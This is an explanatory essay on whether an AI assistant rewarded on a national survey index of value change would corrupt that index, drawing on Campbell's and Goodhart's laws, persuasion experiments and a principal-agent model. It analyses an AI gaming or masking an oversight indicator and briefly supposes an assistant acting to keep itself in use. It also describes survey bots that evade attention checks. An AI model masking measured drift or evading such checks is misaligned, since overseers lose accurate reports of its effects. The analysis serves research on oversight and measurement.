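# Campbell's law and AI: would an AI system corrupt the social indicators used to watch it?

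## Campbell's law and the question it raises about AI

Campbell's law is the claim that a social statistic becomes less trustworthy the more people use it to make decisions, and that this use also damages whatever the statistic measures. Donald T. Campbell, an American social psychologist who studied how to tell whether government programmes work, stated it in the 1970s with crime figures, school tests and production targets in mind. The police officers, teachers and factory managers in those cases could see the number and influence it, and their pay or careers depended on it.

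An AI system could end up in the same position. Researchers have begun to propose indicators of how AI affects people's judgment, culture and influence over society. A system that much of a population consults every day could change such an indicator, and it would benefit from doing so if its developers trained or selected systems according to that indicator. The hardest case is an indicator of value change, meaning a lasting shift in what people care about rather than a passing shift in what they say.

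An indicator is a number, public or secret, meant to show the state of something in society that nobody can observe directly. It is corrupted when it no longer reflects what it is supposed to measure, whether or not anyone intends that.

### Campbell's two claims

Campbell's law appears near the end of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), a long paper on evaluating public programmes. Campbell wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". He added that with use the indicator also becomes more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Campbell referred to "these two laws". Later writers usually cite them as one, but either effect can occur largely without the other.

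When a police force records burglaries as lesser offences, the recorded crime rate becomes inaccurate, but the number of burglaries doesn't change. In Soviet factories, targets distorted the work itself. When planners set targets by weight, factories made the heaviest goods they could, such as the largest nails, and when planners set targets by number of items, factories made the smallest. Factories could report their output accurately and still leave the country short of the nails it needed.

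Campbell's example from Vietnam combines the two. Early estimates of enemy casualties were huge and impossible to verify, so the US military switched to counting only the bodies that the enemy left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to judge battalions by the count. Having bodies to count became a goal, and Campbell partly blamed that pressure for the massacre of villagers at My Lai. The body count was meant to be a better indicator, more cautious than the old one and easier to check, but it was still corrupted once officers' standing depended on it.

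Campbell's comparison of Chicago's vote totals with its census figures comes closer to isolating the cause. Voting had elaborate safeguards, while the census had few and would have been easy to cheat on. Yet people in the region distrusted the vote totals and widely trusted the census, even though it missed many young Black men. Campbell thought they were right, and he explained the difference by how the figures were used. Votes decided jobs, money and power, so people had constant reason to tamper with them. Until shortly before he wrote, hardly anyone had used census data to make political decisions, and for decades politicians had neglected even their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each census.

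On this account, safeguards matter less than the stakes, meaning how much reward depends on the indicator. Reward here means anything that increases the likelihood of behaviour that moves the indicator, such as a salary, a promotion or, for an AI system, a training signal.

Campbell rightly called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". He gave no measurement of the error in either Chicago figure, and in nearly all his other cases something had already gone wrong. The cases show that indicators can fail in these ways under pressure, but not how often or how quickly they do.

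Campbell's remarks on opinion surveys come closest to the problem of measuring values. He expected that American respondents would soon have a right to know, before answering, how an agency would use a survey, and would be free to use the results politically. Where local governments judged their services by such surveys, he predicted campaigns to get residents to answer in a particular way, as well as "efforts comparable to ballot-box stuffing". He also expected more interviewer bias, bandwagon effects from the published results of earlier surveys, and exaggerated complaints from some respondents. He still thought surveys could be useful with the right safeguards, and he wanted research on those safeguards to start before the problems appeared.

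In that forecast, local political organisations distort the results by influencing the respondents. An AI assistant that talks with the respondents every day would have better access to them than any neighbourhood organiser, and its influence would be much harder to spot than a campaign's.

### Campbell's remedies and Ridgway's doubt

Campbell's main advice was to study how people had caught corruption in the past and deliberately build those safeguards, such as outside evaluators, into institutions. He also recommended looking closely at indicators that seemed relatively immune, and named the census and the cost-of-living index. By his account, the census had stayed uncorrupted because nobody used it, so it offers little guidance on protecting an indicator that is in use. Governments did use the cost-of-living index in making decisions, so its resistance, if real, must have had another cause.

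Elsewhere in the paper, Campbell proposed lowering the stakes by having evaluators judge only programmes, never the individuals who run them or benefit from them. He thought this was morally right, and admitted that he also recommended it out of "cowardice", because people whose careers depend on an evaluation have the power to sabotage it and will try. He also wanted agencies to split large evaluations between separate teams that could check each other, and to invite dissenting reports from the staff who had collected the data.

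He also asked evaluators to distrust a number whenever it contradicted what participants and local observers said, until someone understood why. In a physics laboratory, he pointed out, people usually discover a broken meter through their ordinary sense of what it ought to be showing. (An AI system that shapes people's ordinary sense of how their society is doing would weaken this check along with the number.)

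Campbell, like many other commentators, recommended using several indicators at once, while admitting that all of them were imperfect. He noted that V. F. Ridgway, in a 1956 article on performance measures in organisations, doubted that this would help. As the accounting scholar James R. Martin summarises the difficulty, a person who faces several measures has to judge whether extra effort on one will improve overall performance or do more harm elsewhere than good. Combining the measures into a single score requires someone to set the weight of each, and the score can still be changed by changing only the component that is easiest to move. Martin reports that Ridgway found cases of harm from single, multiple and composite measures.

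Ridgway also discussed indicators with no reward attached. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, a digest of the article, workers are likely to read even a measure meant purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. Removing the reward therefore does not make an indicator harmless, at least when it measures people's work.

### Goodhart's law

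Economists reached a similar rule through monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit, an experience that Charles Goodhart (1984) described in *Problems of Monetary Management* as "troublesome and at times unhappy". *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person account, explains what went wrong there and in other countries. Each central bank that wanted a target picked the measure of the money supply that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had chosen were the worst affected.

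At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He recalled that he meant it as a joke and based it on limited observation. Quotations of the law leave out his further point that the authority that sets a target also wants to claim success, and may be reluctant to act when it notices the people it regulates manipulating the outcome. An AI developer with a reassuring indicator of its product's effects would face the same temptation.

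The most familiar wording came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI researchers now use this version too. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, start from it when they ask how optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, affects that goal.

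Goodhart's original formulation concerns a correlation that a controller relies on. It can apply without false figures, and whether or not the economy itself suffers. In Strathern's version, the failure is all-or-nothing, because a measure that becomes a target is no longer any good. In Campbell's version, the pressure on an indicator grows with its use, and only his version includes harm to the thing being measured. Both features matter for an indicator of people's values, because a regulator can choose how much to let depend on it, and the indicator might distort what people care about.

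### From officials to AI systems

Some research on Goodhart's law and machine learning treats people as the manipulators. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), for instance, models people who alter, at some loss to themselves, the data that a prediction model will use on them. With indicators of value change, the AI system might be the one that alters the data about people.

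*What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a forum post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives one reason to expect that an AI system would corrupt the social indicators used to watch it. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work, or build a good model of Bob and search for actions that will win his vote. Both methods suit any goal that is easy to measure over a short time, but not the goal of helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Christiano draws the same contrast between reported life satisfaction and a good life, and between reported crime and actual crime. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can search through vastly more strategies than people can.

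Christiano expects that people will at first notice when a proxy fails and fix it. Eventually, he expects, the fixes will become too complicated for human reasoning, and people will hand them over to systems that also pursue something measurable. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Readers of Christiano's post disputed how far this would go. Donald Hobson imagined a system told to cut crime that makes the crime report form longer so that fewer people report anything. Hobson argued that people would quickly notice, and that the system would need many rounds of correction before it found a trick that nobody caught. Carl Shulman doubted that a partial failure could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything.

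Christiano's argument is a forecast based on how training works, with no data behind it. Hobson's reply is fair for failures that people can easily see, such as a longer form, but it is weaker for changes in values. A slow change in what millions of people care about is harder to spot, and a corrupted indicator would remove one of the main ways to spot it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human work those systems now depend on, even if no AI system plots to bring this about. They proposed metrics to track this process. The economic metrics include AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. For culture, they suggested measuring the proportion of widely consumed content created by people rather than AI,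 and how common and deep relationships between people and AI have become. For politics, they suggested measuring the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it.

Kulveit and colleagues conceded that many of these systems have no external reference point for measuring how well they serve people. Their cultural metrics also have a gap, since they mostly capture exposure, meaning how much a person or group is in contact with AI, directly or through others. People could read machine-written novels for ten years without any change in what they care about.

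*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to values. It used automated analysis to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The study rated potential because transcripts often do not show what users value or what they do afterwards. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A developer who trained on that approval alone would therefore, to some degree, reward the potential for distortion that the indicator is meant to detect.

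Other researchers have put human influence into formulas. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* gives an index for a person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified notation, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines disempowerment as

D = V(alone) − E[V(advised)],

where V(alone) is what the person could have attained without the adviser and E[V(advised)] is the expected value of how things go with it. Both terms use the person's original aims as the yardstick. Changes in the aims themselves, which are what an indicator of value change would have to register, the paper leaves to future work.

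*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that an AI system should softly maximise an aggregate metric of human power, favouring higher scores without always choosing the highest. The metric would then be both the system's goal and a measure of its effects. The paper finds that this objective creates many desirable incentives and some that may be less desirable.

### A national assistant and a yearly survey

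Suppose that most adults in a hypothetical country use one AI assistant. Every year a statistical office surveys a sample of them and uses a 100-point index to score how much weight they give to personal success relative to care for others. The further the index moves from its starting value, the more the developer penalises the assistant in the next round of training.

The index would be hard to interpret even without the penalty. Campbell warned that evaluation assumes a stable society, whose indicators keep roughly the same meaning, and programmes too small to disturb it. He wrote that his methods could not measure the impact of a revolution, and that evaluators usually cannot detect a gradual change from a plain series of yearly figures. An AI assistant that spreads to most of a country over several years may be both too large and too gradual a change for these methods to measure.

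What the penalty adds depends on the assistant's relation to the index. The assistant *sees* the index if it has the figures or can infer them, for example from news reports or from users who mention the survey. It *affects* the index if anything it does changes the score. It has a *reward* at stake if the score makes some of its behaviour more likely, whether through training, a choice between rival assistants, or its own aim to stay in use.

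Any one of these conditions alone does little to corrupt the index. An assistant that only sees the index can read it but not change it. One that only affects the index may change the score by accident, but not in any particular direction. If an assistant has a reward at stake but can neither see nor affect the index, any penalties it receives are a matter of luck.

An indicator that an AI assistant could not influence would suit a regulator very well. Even if the assistant had access to the indicator and was rewarded for a particular score, it would have no way to produce that score. But it is hard to find an indicator of a population's values that the population's own assistant cannot affect.

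The index can become an unintended reward for an assistant that sees and affects it, even if the developer sets no penalty. This can happen if the government would withdraw an assistant whose users had drifted and the assistant has any tendency to keep itself in use. Without such a reward, the arrangement looks safe. Ridgway's warning about information-only measures concerned human workers and may not apply to a machine.

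It is easy to overlook that an AI assistant could corrupt a social indicator without knowing the indicator exists, if it influences people's answers and is rewarded for the results. Training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a good score. Suppose that two versions of an assistant differ by chance in how they discuss selfishness and generosity, and that users of one version give steadier survey answers from year to year. A developer who keeps that version for this reason rewards its way of talking, whether the users' values held steady or only their answers did. Hiding the index from the assistant would stop it from aiming at the index on purpose, but training could still reward behaviour that distorts the answers.

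In the full example, the assistant sees the index and affects it, and its reward depends on it. It can reduce its penalty as the developer hopes, by changing people's values less. It can also take a direct path, moving the index without changing the values the index is meant to measure. It might give users a settled idea of how a sensible person answers questions about success and kindness. Masking occurs when a direct path makes the index show less value change than has occurred. The developer looks only at the index and so gives the same reward either way.

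Campbell's claim about damage to the process would apply even if every respondent answered honestly. The penalty covers drift from any cause, including when people revise their values after a recession, a bereavement or a friend's argument. Training against drift would therefore favour an assistant that persuades people to return to their earlier values. The index would then be flat and accurate, but people would have lost some of their freedom to change their minds.

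## How value change is measured, and where the measurement can be bent

The index in that example is imaginary, but social scientists have run surveys much like it for more than forty years. Researchers infer what people care about from what they answer, do or write. An AI system with many users can interfere with all of this evidence, sometimes by accident.

### Surveys, behaviour and text

The World Values Survey, a network of social scientists, has questioned national samples about religion, work, family and politics since 1981. Its seventh round covered 66 countries and about 90,000 people, who each answered roughly 290 questions, according to *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026). Its organisers planned the eighth round for 2024 to 2026. The best-known summary of the data, the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, uses only ten of the questions to place each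 society on two scales, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. Anything that changed the answers to a few of those ten could therefore change a country's position on the map.

Most survey rounds use a new sample of people, so they show how a country's average has changed but not which people changed. The Dutch branch is an exception. Its project page, *World Value Survey*, describes a panel that lets researchers compare the same people's answers in 2012, 2020 and 2026.

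The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire briefly describes what matters to various imaginary people. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The current version has 57 portraits, three for each of 19 values. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle and sorts them into four groups: Openness to Change, Self-Enhancement (success and power), Conservation (security and tradition) and Self-Transcendence (care for others). Neighbouring values tend to go together, and opposite ones conflict. Because some people rate everything highly, researchers subtract each person's average rating from their scores to measure their priorities. The imaginary index of success against care for others is close to a comparison of Self-Enhancement with Self-Transcendence.

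Economists often prefer to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, contrast these revealed preferences with stated ones. People may not state their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can influence their answers. Behaviour is also hard to interpret, because the same choice can reflect a preference or a mistake, and nobody can separate the two without making assumptions about how people ought to choose.

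Administrative records of donations, volunteering or divorces show revealed preferences on a national scale, and an AI system can shift them without changing anyone's values for long. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had just talked with an AI fundraiser gave about 21 pence more on average than those who had chatted about a neutral topic. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. The charity's accounts would have shown a rise in donations, even though the experiment found no sign of a lasting change in the donors' generosity.

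A change in behaviour can also change values. Franklin and colleagues point out that behaviour often comes before a preference and helps cause it. Someone whose assistant sets up a monthly donation may come to think of themselves as charitable after a few years.

Researchers can also look for values in public text, such as posts and speeches, by counting words or having a program classify statements. This method is cheap and gives daily results. But AI systems write a growing share of social media posts, so researchers first have to work out which sentences came from people.

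### The route from a person's values to the index

Suppose the statistical office in the imaginary country picks Ana for its yearly survey. Her values reach the index only if the office contacts her and she agrees to take part. She must then understand each question and choose an answer, and the office must turn her answers into a score and combine it with everyone else's.

These steps form a line of arrows from Ana's values to the published number. The national assistant may have an arrow of its own that points to her values. If that is its only arrow, the index works: the assistant can move the number only by changing what people care about, and the office will see the change. An arrow from the assistant to any later point in the line is a direct path. Leaving aside everything else that happens in the country,

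change in the index = change through values + change through direct paths.

The office sees only the combined effect of value change and any direct path to the index. If the assistant has changed people's values enough to raise the index by six points, and a direct path lowers it by five, the office publishes a rise of one point because the direct path masks most of the value change. If values haven't changed and a direct path raises the index by five points, the office reports a value change that never happened.

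An AI assistant that screens calls and sorts letters could distort the survey's sample directly, because it may discard the invitation as junk. People who give an assistant these tasks are probably heavy users, whose values it has had the most chance to affect. Suppose that half the population are heavy users and their scores have risen by six points, while nobody else's have changed. The true average rise is three points. If heavy users take part half as often as other people, they make up only a third of the sample, and the index rises by two points.

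Survey organisers have long worried about people who don't respond. The International Household Survey Network's catalogue includes the World Values Survey's rules for its earlier rounds. In countries that used a full probability sample, investigators could not replace anyone they failed to reach, and had to plan as many repeat calls as their budget allowed. The ban on replacement stops interviewers from choosing easier households, but repeat calls don't help much if the same AI assistant screens them all.

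### Whether a question keeps its meaning

Ana then reads a portrait of someone who values success. If her assistant has spent years describing success as a calm and balanced life, she may say that the portrait is very like her, although she cares no more about status than before. In that case, the question no longer measures what it did ten years ago, even though its wording is the same.

Statisticians call the property it has lost measurement invariance. A question is invariant between two years if people with the same values would answer it in the same way in both. In a simple model,

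answer = a + b × value + random error,

where a is how readily people agree with the statement whatever their values, and b is how strongly the answer depends on the value. If a and b stay the same, the average answer changes only when the average value does. If b stays the same but a shifts, then

change in average answer = b × (change in average value) + (change in a).

The last term is a direct path if the assistant caused the shift in a.

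When a survey asks several questions about the same value, statisticians can check whether the answers move together. If agreement rises on the question about success but not on those about ambition and recognition, the word "success" has probably changed its meaning. The check fails when changes in meaning shift the answers to all the questions just as a real change in the value would, because no analysis of the survey's answers can then distinguish the two. An AI assistant that talks about ambition in one consistent way could plausibly cause this.

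Small differences between questions can matter a good deal. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) divided Schwartz's questionnaire into three short forms meant to be interchangeable and tried them on 100 people. Scores on the short forms agreed closely with scores on the full questionnaire, but the average for some groups of values differed between forms by up to 0.37 points on the six-point scale. The researchers could correct for this because they knew which form each person had filled in. A survey office can't correct for a change in a word's meaning in the same way, because it has no record of when the change happened.

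The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* keeps the questions that make up its long time series and adds new ones on subjects such as sustainability and the rule of law. Keeping the old wording is necessary for comparing years, but it protects only against changes that the survey's designers make.

### A shift that faded within the session

Rahman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an ordinary conversation with an assistant changes how people fill in Schwartz's questionnaire. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 200 US adults online. In each of three rounds, participants read a real request for advice from Reddit, answered it in at least 30 words, and rated 19 portraits. Every request set personal interests against obligations to other people. In one, the poster had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner preferred to stay.

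Only the second round involved AI. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, who discussed the request with their assistant for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. Each assistant had instructions, which named no values, to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything. The other 50 people, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text about the same request on the same screen and could not reply to it.

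The main outcome was personal focus, calculated as a person's average rating for Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement minus their average for Conservation and Self-Transcendence. From the first round to the second, it rose 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than in the control group, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini. Relative to the spread of scores at the start, these differences are effects of d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, which psychologists would usually call small to medium. Most of the change was in Self-Enhancement.

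In the third round, with a new request and no AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant. About two thirds of the narrowing came from a fall in the assistant groups' personal focus. The rest came from the control group, whose personal focus rose gradually throughout the session. Without a control group, the researchers would have found the assistant users still somewhat above their starting point.

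In the third round only, people who had talked with an assistant had become more alike than the control group in how strongly they favoured some values over others, though not in which values they favoured. An index that reports only an average would not show this.

The study doesn't establish exactly what caused the temporary shift. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of it. The whole session lasted about half an hour, so the study also doesn't show what daily use does over months.

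Questioning these participants only before and immediately after the conversation would have shown a move towards self-interest. The questionnaire doesn't show whether an answer reflects a settled priority or something the respondent was thinking about ten minutes earlier. The same mistake could occur on a large scale in a national survey. Surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (2026) found that about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI every day.

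Suppose that over several years the share of respondents who have just had a conversation like those in the study rises from 5% to 50%. With an average effect of 0.375 points, the index rises by 0.45 × 0.375, or about 0.17 points. This is a fifth of the standard deviation in the study, even though nobody's lasting priorities have changed. If the office surveys 2,000 people each year, the rise is more than six times its standard error. A larger sample would make the office more confident in the wrong conclusion that priorities had changed. The real effect would probably be smaller, since many conversations with assistants are about spreadsheets or recipes.

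Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before they use the assistant, or again after a delay. An office that had the assistant carry out the survey to save money would instead be measuring values while people were using it.

The participants typed their advice themselves, in an editor that blocked pasting, yet it shared more words with their own assistant's replies than with the replies the same assistant gave someone else about the same request. Researchers who study values through public text could therefore remove every machine-written post and would still have some of the machine's vocabulary in what people wrote.

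### Answers that a person did not write

Some survey answers don't come from people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini to complete online surveys. It answers as an invented person with a given age, education, income and home state, keeps a record of its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

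Westwood tested the program on standard attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Researchers have also tried tasks that are easy for a language model but too hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The program declined 97.7% of these. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

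With a short added instruction, the program also favoured one political party throughout a survey while still accurately reporting its invented party membership. Westwood looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 such answers would have changed which candidate was ahead.

It takes more AI-written answers to shift a survey average noticeably than to change who leads in a close race. If AI-written answers make up a share f of the sample, and their average differs from the human average by g points, the index moves by f × g. With 50 AI-written answers in a sample of 1,600 and a gap of 30 points on a 100-point index, the shift is a little under one point. That would be enough to hide most of a one-point change in values in the opposite direction.

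Other survey researchers thought Westwood had overstated the danger. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a survey panel, where the company can check a member's device and past answers. They also want researchers to count separately the people who only get help from AI. One of these critics works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their distinction is still a good one, because Westwood showed what a program can do but didn't measure how many are doing it.

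*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) came closer to counting AI respondents. It used five tests that AI agents often failed and people rarely did. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's MTurk, which has since stopped taking new customers. Some of those who failed online may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text.

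The suspect answers also distorted the measurement of a moral attitude. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and respondents who failed the tests were much more tolerant of it than those who passed. MTurk users as a whole appeared significantly more tolerant than the people tested in person, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the suspect answers.

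One agent escaped detection. Its designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, were not reassured by this, because the cost of running agents has been falling fast. The cost also deters only people who take the survey for the money. Someone who wants to change the result could generate 52 answers at that price for about $324, although they would still need accounts that the panel selects.

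Most people who have an agent answer their surveys probably aren't trying to move the index. Tchernichovski and Jacoby describe them as participants trying to earn a few dollars. If more people do this each year, and the agents' answers differ from human ones, the index will drift without anyone intending it.

Westwood thinks surveys that recruit people by postal address are probably immune to invented respondents. But Ana, whose address is real, can still ask her assistant how to answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open question. This suggests outside help but doesn't prove it. Aung (2026) notes in *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses* that surveys depend on the assumption that an answer reflects the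 respondent's own beliefs and experience. If Ana's answer is partly the assistant's, the office can't tell which part.

### Coding and publication

When the office turns Ana's answers into scores, it subtracts her average rating from each one, a standard correction that can mislead. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, scores for care for others fell among people who had used an assistant, though the ratings behind them hardly changed. These people had given higher ratings overall, so subtracting their average lowered the score. It would have been wrong to report that their compassion had declined.

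If too few people respond, the office might be tempted to fill the gaps with simulated respondents. Atif and colleagues gave AI models the profiles of about 1,200 real participants in the World Values Survey and had the models hold some 4,000 conversations. From the outset, more than half of the simulated people failed to express their assigned values. Moderate profiles tended to collapse towards traditional and survival values. An index that included such respondents would partly measure how the model tends to answer.

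The published figure can also affect the next survey. Ana may ask her assistant what the latest results mean, and its explanation could influence what she considers a normal answer when she is surveyed the following year.

### Persuasion that lasts

If AI systems could not change what people think for more than an hour, any movement they caused in an index would be measurement error. The best evidence that they can comes from the series of experiments that included the donations to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate UK policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or AI persuader. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans, including champion debaters and professional canvassers.

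Five to ten months later, 2,782 people rated the proposals again. The AI conversations had initially moved ratings by 12.9 points compared with a neutral chat, and 1.9 points of that effect remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A survey taken straight after the AI conversation would have overstated the lasting effect almost sevenfold. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

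*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that came closer to measuring changes in values, as distinct from opinions about policies. In it, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of an AI model. One version argued from moral rules, and the other from what would produce the most well-being. Two weeks later, each group still leaned towards the principles of its own version. The groups differed by d = 0.53 in their inclination towards rules and by d = 0.73 in their inclination towards consequences. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their verdicts without having adopted a principle. Lyu and colleagues considered two weeks long enough to limit this.

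In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also found shifts that lasted two weeks, in a study of 53 people. Participants rated how immoral acts were on a nine-point scale, and the chatbot tried to lower ratings above the middle and raise those below it. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out as the explanation, and ratings did not change after neutral conversations. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so asking Ana whether her assistant has changed her mind may reveal very little.

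The lasting shifts all followed conversations in which the AI system argued for something. The thinking partner in Rahman and colleagues' study did not, and its effect on average priorities faded within the session. Most assistants rarely argue for a moral theory, but they talk with the same people repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the real-world effect may depend on how often this happens. In *Tailored to you*, participants felt closer to the AI model and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on. If small lasting effects add up over years, they could become much larger than two points. To detect them, a yearly survey would have to separate them from the larger, shorter-lived effects of whatever respondents had discussed with their assistants that day.

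## Why rewarding an indicator weakens it

Accidental errors can push the index up or down, but a penalty for measured drift (value change, in index points) favours the errors that make drift look smaller.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sorted the failures that Goodhart's law describes into four variants, according to their cause.

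The mildest variant is *regressional*. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose the developer tries twenty versions of the assistant in twenty towns and keeps the one whose town shows the least drift. That version probably did limit drift, but its survey sample was probably also favourable. If the versions' real effects and the survey's errors vary by the same amount, and both follow bell curves, then on average half of the winner's apparent lead is luck. This happens with any inexact measure, though the chosen version is still better, on average, than one picked at random.

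In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was built to measure. The statistical office may have checked its index in years when the score moved by a point or two, and found that steady scores accompanied steady values. A score that stays still for ten years is outside the range it checked, and could come from people who have settled on a stock answer.

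A *causal* failure comes from the regulator's own intervention. Builders who rely on a map of wind speeds can put up so many windmills that they change the wind. Similarly, suppose people who often reflect on their priorities have steadier values and also give steadier answers, so the government orders every assistant to take its users through a weekly exercise on what matters to them. Users get practice at describing themselves, and their answers become steadier whether or not their values do. The index becomes less useful even though nobody has cheated.

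The *adversarial* variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant link most closely to Campbell's law, involves another agent with its own goals. A training penalty fits a subtype they call the cobra effect, after a possibly invented story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In this subtype, an authority offers an incentive, and the agent responds by changing some other cause of the measure that had previously stayed constant. Before the national assistant existed, little could change what a whole population understood by the word "success", so the survey's designers could safely ignore that cause, but the assistant can change it.

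### Real improvement and masking

Whether an incentive mostly improves conduct or only improves the figures depends on which is easier. The standard treatment is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom tried to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when an employer could easily measure some of the work. In their model, a worker divides effort among several activities, and pay depends on imperfect signals of those activities. The signals may also respond to things the employer doesn't want, such as the manipulation of accounts.

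A small version of the model fits the assistant. Suppose that its ordinary work would cause 5 points of drift in a year. It can reduce the real drift by e points, perhaps by giving more balanced advice, and it can mask another g points through a direct path. So

true drift = 5 − e,

measured drift = 5 − e − g.

Each point off the measured drift earns a reward of w. Reducing drift costs the assistant e²/2k and masking it costs g²/2m, so each further point costs more than the last. A large k means that real improvement is cheap, and a large m means that masking is cheap. For an AI system, a cost is anything else in training that counts against the behaviour, such as lower ratings from users who wanted a firmer answer. The most rewarding behaviour maximises

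w(e + g) − e²/2k − g²/2m.

The assistant gains from further real improvement until the extra cost, e/k, equals the reward, w. It therefore stops at e = wk, and the same reasoning gives g = wm. The results below use k = 0.4.

| Reward per point (w) | Ease of masking (m) | True drift | Drift the index shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
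| 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Four fifths of the apparent improvement is real when masking is hard, but only one fifth is real when masking is easy. In the easy case, doubling the reward removes another 0.4 points of real drift and hides another 1.6. At a reward of 2.5, the office would report no change even though the country's values had moved by 4 points.

So a higher reward improves the assistant's conduct a little, but it is worthwhile only if that improvement outweighs the harm done by masking drift, for example by delaying a response. With m at 1.6, each unit of reward hides four times as much drift as it removes. If a hidden point does more than a quarter as much harm as a point of real drift, the country would be better off with no reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly note in a footnote that where manipulation wastes resources, the best incentive balances that waste against the real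 work it encourages.

The table rests on the optimistic assumption that masking doesn't interfere with real improvement. Holmstrom and Milgrom focused mainly on efforts that compete. Teachers whose pay depends on tests of basic skills, for example, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. An assistant might face a similar conflict, since openly laying out both sides of a question is hard to combine with teaching people a stock answer. If the conflict adds a cost of 0.5 × e × g, then at w = 1 and m = 1.6 the assistant reduces real drift by only about 0.1 points instead of 0.4, and masks 1.5. True drift is then 4.9, while the index shows 3.4.

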